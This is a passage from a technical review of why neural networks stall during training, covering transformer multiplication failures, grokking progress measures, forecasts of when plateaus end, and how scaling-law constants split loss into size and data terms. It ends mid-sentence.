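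Zarechnev's ablations are harder to interpret. Making all the normalization steps share one set of weights reduced accuracy to 61.5% in a 170-parameter model, but did no harm at 74 parameters. The smaller model had a narrower internal vector and one attention head instead of two, and its single head could use the full width. It's therefore unclear whether the larger model lacked the capacity to work with shared weights or just didn't learn how. But the result shows that an ablation's effect at one model size may not hold at another.

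Rescues can have the same flaw. In Altabaa and colleagues' task of looking up a link in a graph, the extra labels came with a change in the order of the input. Extra training targets, such as the running sum that rescued a transformer on four-digit multiplication, may also require more output weights. The rescue is valid if researchers can delete those weights after training and the model still gives the right answers, because the remaining model has the original architecture.

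## How was the failure of transformers on four-digit multiplication diagnosed?

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes a rare case in which one team both changed the training of a stalled model and examined its internals to find what was missing. The team trained a transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers until it stalled, then found a training method with which the same architecture succeeded. They compared the two networks and used the difference to fix the original training.

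### A stall on the training data

The model had two layers with four attention heads each and started from random weights. Its training data consisted of 80,800 products. It read and wrote every number with the units digit first, because carries move from the units upwards. It had to output the eight digits of the answer without writing any intermediate steps.

After 13 passes through the data, the model got about 1% of products and 81% of digits right. After 60 passes, neither figure had changed. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

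If errors fell evenly and independently on all eight digits, 81% accuracy per digit would yield about 19% correct products (0.81⁸). The actual figure was about 1%, which suggests that the errors clustered in a few digits. Accuracy on the training products was also about 1%, so this wasn't a failure to generalize.

### One product by hand

Number the digits of the factors from the right, so that the first factor is a₃a₂a₁a₀ and the second is b₃b₂b₁b₀. Each digit cₖ of the answer then comes from one column of a long multiplication:

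- sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k
- tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, the running sum, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column
- cₖ = the last digit of tₖ
- rₖ = tₖ without its last digit, which is the carry to the next column

For 8331 × 5015, the calculation is as follows.

| k | Products in the column | sₖ | Carry in | Running sum tₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
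| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 41,779,965.

Column 3 has the most products, four, and the carry into it depends on the six products in the columns before it. The highest digits depend on even more products, but a rough estimate is often enough to find them. Since 8331 lies between 8300 and 8400, and 5015 between 5000 and 5100, the answer lies between 41.5 and 42.84 million and must start with 4. A rough estimate is not enough for the middle digits. Changing 8331 to 8332 gives 41,784,980, which has the same top three digits, but c₃ changes from 9 to 4 and c₄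 from 7 to 8.

The digits the model has already written aren't enough to determine the next one, because they don't include the carries. A 9 in column 3 could come from a running sum of 9, 19, 29, 39 or 49, and the next digit depends on which sum it was. In 9999 × 9999, the carry out of column 3 reaches 35. To write a middle digit, the model has to combine information from many positions in the input, which Bai and colleagues call a long-range dependency.

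### Written steps that gradually disappear

The training method that worked, implicit chain of thought, trains a model on written steps but makes it answer without them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea, using a teacher model that wrote out its steps and a second network that learned to predict the teacher's internal states. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) replaced this with a simpler method that needs only one model, and Bai and colleagues used this method.

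At first, the model learns to write out the full working. For 8331 × 5015, this means multiplying 8331 by each digit of 5015 and keeping a running total: 41,655 + 83,310 = 124,965, then adding 0 and 41,655,000. After each pass through the data, the training program deletes another eight tokens from the start of the working. The working for a four-digit product has about 46 tokens, so after roughly six passes none is left and the model must go directly from the factors to the answer.

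With this method, the two-layer model converged after 13 passes and got all 1,000 test products right. By then it took input in the same format as the failing model and wrote no extra tokens. This shows that the architecture can do four-digit multiplication, so the stall at 1% was due to incomplete learning.

The proof covers only four-digit numbers. Deng and colleagues reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit factors with the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* cites a proof that no fixed-precision transformer can multiply numbers of all lengths.

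According to that 2025 paper, addition faces no such obstacle. The limit for a particular network is unclear. GPT-2 Small still needed some of its written steps to multiply 11-digit numbers, which Deng and colleagues attribute to limited capacity. But their training method is fragile. On seven-digit factors, training failed when they deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. On nine-digit factors, one run succeeded and another failed with only the random seed changed. The failure at 11 digits is therefore weak evidence of a capacity limit.

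*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers some theory on why gradually removing the intermediate steps during training helps. It proves that a transformer can learn the parity of a hidden set of bits from a similar curriculum, even though training on answers alone provides almost no useful gradient for that task. The proof applies to a modified transformer with fixed gates in place of residual connections.

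### What the failing network lacks

Bai and colleagues now had two networks with the same architecture, one of which could multiply. They compared them in three ways.

The first test replaced one digit of a factor with a random one and measured how much the model's scores for each digit of the answer changed. In a network that multiplies correctly, the tens digit of a factor should affect the tens digit of the answer and the digits above it, but not the units digit. The successful network showed this pattern. In the failing network, the lower digits of the factors didn't affect the middle digits of the answer as they should have.

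Next, they looked for the running sum using a linear probe, which estimates a quantity from a network's internal vector by multiplying each number in the vector by a weight and adding the results. The weights are fitted after the network has been trained. The probe's estimates of t₂ to t₆ were much more accurate for the successful network than for the failing one. The written steps in the successful network's training text went row by row and never contained these column sums, so the network had not simply memorized them. The poor result for the failing network is harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information stored in another form.

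The third comparison, of attention, showed that each first-layer head in the successful network usually attended to just two digits, one from each factor. The head output a weighted average of the vectors for those digits, and later parts of the network can compute the digits' product from that average. The network did this at many positions in the text, including within the second factor, so it stored information about different pairs in different places. The second layer then retrieved the relevant pairs.

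For c₂ in the worked example, one first-layer head had collected a₁ and b₁ (3 and 1) at the position of b₂, and another had collected a₀ and b₂ (1 and 0) there. The pair a₂ and b₀ (3 and 5) was available at the position of b₀. Two second-layer heads read from these and a few other positions, which also held the pairs needed for the carry. Together, these pairs give the network enough information to reach a running sum of 19 and write 9.

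The failing network had not developed this storage and retrieval system. Its final layer also showed no clear arrangement of the ten digits, whereas the successful network placed them at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one face and odd digits on the other.

These differences don't establish what caused the stall. A network that gets the middle digits wrong must lack something that a successful one has, and the missing structure could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Bai and colleagues had to intervene in training to test their explanation.

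### Loss and gradient for each digit

The average loss hid large differences in progress between digits. Bai and colleagues plotted the loss for each digit separately and found that the failing model learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ almost immediately and c₂ somewhat later, but never learned c₃ to c₆. The 12-layer model showed a similar pattern.

Once the model had learned a digit, the gradient from that digit fell to nearly zero. Eventually only the middle digits produced gradients well above zero, yet their losses stayed flat. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum.

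The curves don't prove that the model is at a local optimum. There, the gradient averaged over all the data is zero, but gradients from small batches vary randomly and can stay well above zero in size. The same curves could come from a nearly flat region, or from a useful signal too weak to stand out from the noise, as happens with parity. Measuring the gradient over the full training set and the curvature of the loss around the stalled weights would help distinguish these possibilities. The distinction matters for forecasts because longer training is less likely to help at a local optimum.

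### Training the network to predict the running sum

If the missing running sum was the obstacle, then rewarding the network for computing it should end the stall. Bai and colleagues attached a linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output tₖ just as the model was about to write cₖ. For 8331 × 5015, the targets were 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. The total loss was

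loss on the answer + λ × (mean squared error of the predicted running sums)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The two-layer model now reached 99% accuracy without ever training on written steps. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, with c₅ last. Nothing in the network reads the output of the extra predictors, so deleting them after training changes no answer and the rescue is valid.

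The running sums can be computed from the factors, so in principle they gave the model no new information, but they changed the gradient. The ordinary loss compares only the digit, so it doesn't reward an internal estimate of 48 for being close to a running sum of 49. The squared error is lower for 48 than for 40, so the network can improve step by step. This may be part of why the extra loss worked.

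The rescued network developed a similar system for storing and retrieving pairs, along with one head that attended to all the relevant digits at once. It is therefore a second existence proof, with a slightly different solution. But the method requires knowing a good algorithm beforehand, and for most capabilities that matter to a safety case, nobody could write down the intermediate values to train on.

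### Would longer training or a larger model have worked?

The university's publicity claimed more than the experiments support. According to UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, the model cannot escape "no matter how long it trains, or how large it scales", because it lacks an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* repeats this. The explanation is wrong, because the networks that succeeded had the same architecture as the one that failed.

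The claim about training time rests on 60 passes through 80,800 examples, or about 4.8 million products. Plateaus can last much longer than that before ending. A later experiment suggests that the stall persists with more training. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million different products, with the highest digit written first and a learning rate six times that of Bai and colleagues. After 200,000 steps of 128 products each, about 25.6 million in total, the model still had not learned the middle digits. This was a single run, and it can't show that the stall would last forever.

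The claim about size is even weaker. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95% as a sign that scaling doesn't solve the problem, but 95% is far above 1%. The model comes from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, who credit "sufficient training data" for its accuracy. They trained it on a curriculum of 50 million examples, over 600 times as many as the two-layer model had. Size was probably not the main reason for its success, since a version with 100 million parameters reached 80%.

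Other models trained without written steps have also done much better than 1%. Deng, Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained GPT-2 models on 808,000 products. GPT-2 Small got 29% right, Medium 76% and Large 34%. Large's lower score than Medium's probably reflects incomplete learning, as with the plain 56-layer image classifier. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a small GPT trained on a mixture of two-, three- and four-digit products got 80.5% of the four-digit ones right.

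Mixing lengths may help because a model can learn to handle carries on short numbers first. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports accurate multiplication of numbers with up to about 15 digits, after the researchers padded shorter numbers with zeros and reversed the answer. Bai and colleagues already reversed their numbers, so reversal alone is not enough. None of these comparisons isolates a single cause, because the models also differed in size, data or pretraining. They do show that the 1% plateau depends on the training recipe, and that transformers can get well past it without written steps or running sums.

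### Are long-range dependencies the cause?

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the factors in a line and processing them in a fixed number of layers. Wei instead arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

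This set-up gives the network much of the solution, because the input already contains the pairwise products and training showed it the correct next state of the grid at every step. The network also takes more steps for longer numbers, which a single forward pass through a transformer cannot do. Wei's result shows that multiplication doesn't require long-range connections when a network can repeat local steps, but the transformer still has to handle those connections.

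Satariyan and colleagues put a space between consecutive digits, and three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%, compared with 1% for the run without spaces. They used the ordinary loss and gave the model no extra information about carries, and the spaces moved the digits further apart in the text. This more directly shows that distance and an ordinary loss can't fully explain the stall, even though supervising the running sum ended it.

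Without spaces, the vector at each position in the answer has to both represent the digit just written and predict the next one. A space may help because its vector only has to predict the next digit. Satariyan and colleagues found that the network stored the carry at the spaces, as an angle around a ring. A linear probe reads a ring poorly, so the probe Bai and colleagues used might have missed a carry stored this way.

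To check that the network used the ring, Satariyan and colleagues replaced the vector at one of these positions with one from another product that had the same or nearly the same column sum but a different carry. For c₃, the network wrote the digit implied by the new carry in up to 84% of cases. Since the column sums matched, the vector might have held the running sum rather than the carry alone, but either way the network was using the quantity that the long-range dependency requires.

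The transformer's success with spaces doesn't quite show that it could succeed without them, because each extra token gives it another position at which to compute. The two formats therefore don't test the same calculation. Satariyan and colleagues propose putting spaces only in the factors or only in the answer, and replacing them with a different filler token. Those runs would help show whether the network benefits from the extra positions, the additional computation or the way the spaces line up the digits.

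## Do measurements inside a model show whether a plateau will end?

The network that stalled on four-digit multiplication lacked the running sums that a successful network with the same architecture had formed. A developer can't decide whether to keep training just from knowing what is missing. It would help to know whether the missing structure is slowly growing while the score stays flat. Researchers use the term "progress measure" for a quantity inside a network that changes before the score does. They have studied these measures mostly in small networks whose plateaus end abruptly.

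The best-known example is grokking, or delayed generalization. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in transformers with about 400,000 parameters that had to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. One model, trained on half of its table, got almost every training example right within 1,000 steps. But it showed little sign of generalizing before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do equally well on the other half. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 could easily have concluded that the network could only memorize.

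The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On the task of combining permutations of five objects, training sets of 25% to 30% of the table were just large enough. In that range, removing another 1% of the data made the median delay 40% to 50% longer. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalize within the usual 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table. This isn't strong evidence of a capacity limit, since the division model took ten times as long to succeed.

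The delay also depends on the training method. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of algorithmic task where it first appeared. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, they controlled grokking through the size of the starting weights.

### A circuit that forms before the score improves

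Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113 after grokking. The network turns each number into angles on several circles and adds the angles. For each possible answer c, it then computes a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five values of k, which they call key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When c is the correct answer, every cosine is 1. A single frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one 5.

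Nanda and colleagues used this algorithm to define two progress measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss after they remove everything from its output scores except the five key frequencies and a constant. It measures how well the general solution works by itself. The excluded loss is the network's loss on the training data after they remove only the key frequencies, which measures how well the network can still do by memorization.

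The network trained on 30% of all pairs and began to generalize after around 10,000 passes through them. The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

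During the second phase, the network was gradually replacing memorized answers with the general algorithm, although its scores on both old and new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came in the third phase, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution.

This explains the plateau well in hindsight, but nobody could have used it to predict when the plateau would end. Nanda and colleagues read the five frequencies off the finished network, so neither measure was available during training. They also tracked how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, which can be measured without knowing the frequencies in advance. That measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when the loss on new pairs was already dropping. They acknowledge that they cannot predict when the change will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

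### Hidden progress on parities

In a parity task, a model must tell whether the number of ones among certain bits of a string is odd or even. If any subset of a long string's bits could matter, the gradient contains almost no information about which ones do. If only a few bits matter, there are far fewer candidate subsets, and the gradient is more useful. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this sparse version, using strings of up to 30 bits of which two to four mattered. With a suitable learning rate, each kind of network solved each case within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Most runs showed a long plateau at chance accuracy, then improved rapidly.

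Training that produces such a curve does not seem to be searching at random for the right bits. If it were, some runs would succeed early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that shared the same starting weights also finished at similar times, even when they trained on different random examples.

In one study, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training grew during the plateau. This measure behaves differently when the labels are pure noise, so researchers can use it to tell slow learning from no learning. They can compute it without knowing which input bits determine the label. It may not work as well for language models, which are always learning something, so a large change in a weight could reflect progress on any of thousands of other tasks.

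A simplified network shows why the score can hide so much progress. It divides the input into k groups, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. If every weight starts at 1 and k = 3, the weight w on each relevant bit grows at a rate of w². This gives

w = 1/(1 − t)

where t is the time, in units that make training finish at t = 1. The other weights don't change. Suppose each group has 10,000 bits. Halfway through training, w has doubled to 2, but the irrelevant bits in each group add up to a random number with a typical size of 100. The network's accuracy is therefore only 50.0002%. At t = 0.97 it is still only about 51%, and it reaches nearly 100% in the remaining 3% of the time. Anyone who could look up the right three weights would have seen steady growth throughout.

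### Inside a transformer's plateau

In grokking, the model first memorizes a fixed training set. Plateaus also occur when every training example is new, so memorization can't be the cause. Gopalani and Hu studied this case in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), using a task they call moving-window sum. The model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It must copy the first and then output the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. For an input that begins 5, 9, 14, the correct output begins 5, 14, 6.

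The transformer had one layer and one attention head. It omitted the usual step that converts attention scores into proportions, because other researchers had suggested that this step causes plateaus by shrinking gradients. The plateau appeared anyway, as it did in models with ordinary attention. Each training step used 256 new examples and no weight decay.

The model quickly learned the partial solution of copying the first number, but its other outputs were mostly repetitions. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of outputs were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. The internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, and their average cosine similarity rose to about 0.95 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles). The first position was an exception, since the model already got it right.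 None of this was present before training, so training caused it.

The model also learned partial solutions to other tasks. When it was trained to add numbers of up to four digits, it first learned the sum's leading digit, which is always 0 or 1.

To look for hidden progress, Gopalani and Hu measured how much of the model's attention goes to the right places:

attention progress = (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over the pairs in Ω) / (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs)

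Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention score from position i to position j, and Ω is the set of pairs that the correct solution needs. The third output, for example, needs the second and third inputs. Attention spread evenly over the available positions would score about 0.08. The measure rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss barely moved.

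A measure can rise before the score does without influencing it, so Gopalani and Hu changed the attention directly. When they multiplied the attention scores in Ω by 10 from the start, the model learned faster and cosine similarity peaked at about 0.6. Starting at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. When they multiplied the same scores by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer.

They also copied parts of a trained model into a new one, froze them and trained the rest. Copying the embeddings and the weights that determine attention removed any noticeable plateau, but copying only the feed-forward network or only the embeddings did not. This is good evidence that the plateau lasted because the model's attention had not yet developed, at least on this task.

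Gopalani and Hu then looked for the same signs in language models, using questions from a science test. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between internal vectors was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest version available, to about 0.43 at step 600.

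Repetition and parallel vectors therefore carry over to larger models, but attention progress doesn't, because nobody knows which pairs belong in Ω for ordinary text. The first two signs are of limited use for forecasting. They occur at the very beginning of pretraining and had largely faded in OLMo-2 by step 600, when the model still had nearly everything to learn. A model that stalls on one skill much later may show neither. Parallel vectors can also occur without a plateau. On a task where the correct output is a single repeated token, similarity rose to about 0.5 after one step, and the loss had no noticeable plateau.

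### How long a plateau should last

If theory predicts that a plateau will last a million steps, a flat score after ten thousand is no reason to give up. For sparse parities, such predictions exist. Gradient descent with a constant level of noise needs a number of steps that grows at least like n raised to a power proportional to k, whatever the architecture. For the simplified network with k groups, Barak and colleagues also proved an upper limit that grows roughly like

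(n/k)^(2k − 1)

With three relevant bits, the limit grows as the fifth power of the input length n, so doubling n multiplies the limit by 32. The actual time may grow more slowly. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks, the time followed a power of n for short inputs, but the exponent increased as inputs got longer, so someone extrapolating from short inputs would have expected the plateau to end sooner than it did.

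Altabaa and colleagues' transformers rarely found two or three relevant bits in long strings, but each run lasted only 2,048 steps, with strings of up to 256 bits. Barak and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 steps for strings of at most 30 bits. The failures on long strings are therefore weak evidence of what longer training would have achieved.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites a companion paper that derives matching upper and lower bounds on the grokking delay from a ratio of weight sizes and an effective contraction rate. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) measured how the delay depends on weight decay. One-layer transformers learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of all pairs, with three random seeds at each weight decay setting. The table shows when their accuracy on new pairs passed 50%.

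| Weight decay | Mean steps until generalization |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |

The delay is roughly 9,000 × (weight decay)^(−1.23) steps, although this formula is 26% too low at a weight decay of 0.2. Extrapolating to 0.01 gives a delay of about 2.5 million steps. Nanda and colleagues found that the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorized one. If so, weight decay pushes the network towards the general solution, which would explain why the delay shrinks as weight decay increases.

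Yang reports that the network never generalizes without weight decay, based on three runs that stopped after 50,000 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2, the average run took longer than that to generalize. Nanda and colleagues likewise saw no grokking on their task without weight decay or some other form of regularization. However, Power and colleagues' division model, which took close to a million steps to generalize, had no weight decay. It also trained on half of the table, which may have helped a great deal. In Yang's experiments, increasing the training data from 30% to 50% of all pairs cut the delay from 8,900 steps to 1,250. A network without weight decay may therefore stay on its plateau for a very long time, but these experiments don't show that it would stay there forever.

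Yang also proposes an indicator that needs no labels. To compute it, Yang fits round clusters to the network's internal vectors and compares their tightness with the point at which one merged cluster should split into several. The indicator crossed this point within about 60 steps in all 15 runs of the main comparison, including the three without weight decay, and it ended higher in those three than in any other group. It therefore can't distinguish a network that is about to generalize from one that is far from generalizing. Yang's forecasts work only when combined with the measured effect of weight decay, which took 18 complete runs to establish.

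### A forecast based on spectral entropy

In April 2026, Truong and colleagues proposed a way to predict the remaining time directly. They take the internal vectors just before the output layer for 512 training examples and calculate how the variation among them divides between different directions. If pₖ is the share of the variance along direction k and there are d directions, the spectral entropy is

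H = −(sum of pₖ log pₖ) / log d

The entropy is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if it all lies along one. The transformers had 128 directions. On addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the models generalized, which is equivalent to a drop from about 44 equally used directions to about 19.

From ten runs they derived a formula for the time left:

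remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The paper's average error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made one step before generalization, when predicting immediate generalization would have been more accurate. Over the whole plateau, the formula explains about half of the variation in the remaining time (R² = 0.543), and the median error is 21%. For a single run, the 95% interval is about 6,000 steps in either direction, which is wide given that the average run took only 14,360 steps in total. If the entropy is 0.709, for example, the formula predicts about 5,500 more steps, but the interval runs from zero to 11,500.

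The threshold is also less reliable than the paper suggests. Truong and colleagues state that the entropy fell below 0.609 before generalization in every run. But 0.609 is the average at the moment of generalization, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so in at least one run the model generalized while the entropy was still well above the threshold. A different criterion, a drop of more than 0.05 over five measurements, was met before generalization in all ten runs, by about 1,000 steps on average. For permutations of five objects, the average entropy at generalization was 0.655, so a new task needs its own threshold, which has to be found from runs that have already succeeded.

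The signal can also appear without any generalization. Truong and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network on addition modulo 41, and its entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but after 80,000 steps its accuracy on new pairs was still close to zero. They suggest that the network had concentrated on directions that don't help with the task. A second measure did stay near zero, but it checks whether the main directions match the frequencies used in the known solution, so it again requires knowing the solution.

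To test whether falling entropy drives generalization, one experiment blended 10% of another example's vector into each vector during training. This kept the entropy up and delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps. The paper acknowledges that the blending also gives the output layer corrupted inputs, which could slow learning for other reasons.

Truong and colleagues suggest that if the entropy stops falling, the model is unlikely to generalize however long it trains. This claim would be very useful for a safety case, but they offer little support for it. In an extended experiment with blending, two of 30 runs had not generalized when training stopped at 50,000 steps, and nobody knows whether they would have with more training. The method is best seen as preliminary, since a small team has tested it on one-layer transformers and two kinds of task.

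### Testing forecasts on models that cannot learn the task

A signal that a model will soon learn a skill is useful only if it doesn't also appear in models that will never learn it, and most studies don't check this. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, deliberately trained models that would never learn the skill. The skill was induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again. Transformers usually do this with two attention heads in different layers. The first, called a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to each position, and the second uses this information to find the match.

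Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. An alarm went off when a model's previous-token head passed a fixed strength. The median alarm came 975 steps before the model learned induction, about 15% of the time it took to learn it, and models with earlier alarms almost always learned induction earlier. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, predicted the order in which the models learned equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

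Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs. The predicted interval contained the true time in all ten runs with a wider model and in nine of ten with a different language. The gap between alarm and success was roughly proportional to the total time, with success coming at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. A version of the rule using this ratio passed a further test at a new learning rate.

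For comparison, Howe trained ten two-layer models on text without repetitions, where induction doesn't help, and five one-layer models, which can't perform this kind of induction. The alarm didn't go off in any of the 15. In another language, where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Also requiring an early improvement in the model's behavior removed these false alarms.

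The same project tested a spectral measure that needs no labels, which is closer to what Truong and colleagues propose. It first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in grokking experiments. In a confirmation test, it gave false alarms and turned out to respond mostly to a change Howe had made to the training. The spectral entropy forecast hasn't had a comparable test, apart from the one on the feed-forward network, where the forecast was wrong.

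Howe's experiments cover only one skill in small models, although the previous-token head also formed first in public versions of Pythia and two generations of OLMo. As Howe points out, most capabilities that worry AI developers have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models also have only one training run of each and no comparison models in which the capability cannot appear.

### When nobody knows the solution

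According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of the same training run. The main weakness of this approach is that researchers need to know part of the mechanism in advance: the key frequencies for restricted loss, the correct pairs for attention progress, and, for Howe's alarm, the fact that induction depends on a previous-token head. Such measures are least available for a capability that no model has yet learned, which is when a forecast would matter most.

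Measures that don't require a known solution give less warning or more false alarms. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the overall size of the weights usually changes only when the model generalizes or later, and that measures based on the spectrum of the weights give limited warning. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) looks at the shape of the loss around the current weights and compares runs that grok with runs without weight decay. This comparison is helpful, but a run without weight decay may only be learning more slowly, so it isn't a reliable example of a model that will never learn.

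A model may also find a solution that the measure wasn't designed to detect. The transformer that multiplied with spaces between the digits stored its carries around a ring, which linear probes detect poorly. The transformer that memorized a graph arranged its vectors by distance instead of building a lookup table. In both cases, a measure designed for the expected solution could have stayed low while the model was learning. Researchers could look for precursors in smaller models that already have the capability, but a larger model might learn it differently.

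A lack of visible progress is therefore only weak evidence that a plateau will last. Howe found that across 80 runs that eventually learned induction, the alarm came on average after 84% of the time needed, and never before 74%. A developer who checked any of these models 70% of the way through would have seen no alarm, although all of them later succeeded. A developer also can't tell from a missing alarm whether a model lacks capacity or suitable data. The alarm never went off in the one-layer models, which had a capacity limit, or in the two-layer models trained on text without repetitions, which had the same architecture as the 30 that succeeded and lacked only suitable data.

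## Can scaling laws tell a small model from an undertrained one?

Unlike most progress measures, scaling laws don't require knowing part of the solution in advance. They are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training, and researchers fit them to the final losses of many runs. The standard law covers pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It has separate terms for size and data, so it seems that a large size term would mean the model is too small and a large data term would mean it is undertrained.

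### The law and a worked example

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this law to over 400 models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are fitted constants. E is the irreducible loss, which even the best possible predictor would have. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, which would remain even with unlimited data. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training data. Ideally, the size term equals the approximation error, and the data term equals the sum of the estimation and optimization errors.

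The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, they give

size term = 406.4 / (10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 406.4 / 1,148 ≈ 0.354

data term = 410.7 / (2 × 10¹⁰)^0.28 ≈ 410.7 / 766 ≈ 0.536

The data term makes up 60% of the avoidable loss, so the model looks more undertrained than small.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked these constants by reconstructing 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when the number raised to that power is in the billions, and that the program that fitted the law had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table shows what each version implies for the same model.

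| Constants | Irreducible loss | Size term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.690 | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.580 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.531 |
| 2024 refit | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |

With the refit, the size and data terms are equal. The total loss is almost the same as with the unrounded 2022 constants, but the data term is 0.12 lower and the irreducible loss is 0.12 higher. Rounding the refit's exponents to 0.35 and 0.37 would change the size term to 0.34 and the data term to 0.32, so the exponents need more than two decimal places here.

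The two unrounded versions agree better on the gain from ten times more data than on the gain from unlimited data. Ten times more data would lower the loss by 0.23 with the 2022 constants and by 0.20 with the refit. Unlimited data would lower it by 0.48 with the 2022 constants and by 0.36 with the refit. A law can therefore be useful for planning the next model and still estimate the asymptote poorly, where the asymptote is the value the curve approaches as data or size grows without bound.

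The example also shows why a flat loss curve is weak evidence that training has finished. Under the refit, 10% more data would lower the loss by only 0.012, so the curve would look nearly level on a chart even though the data term would still be about 0.34.

### Why the split is uncertain

Many developers train every model in a series with the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20. Such a series can't separate size from data. If D = kN and the two exponents are equal, the law becomes

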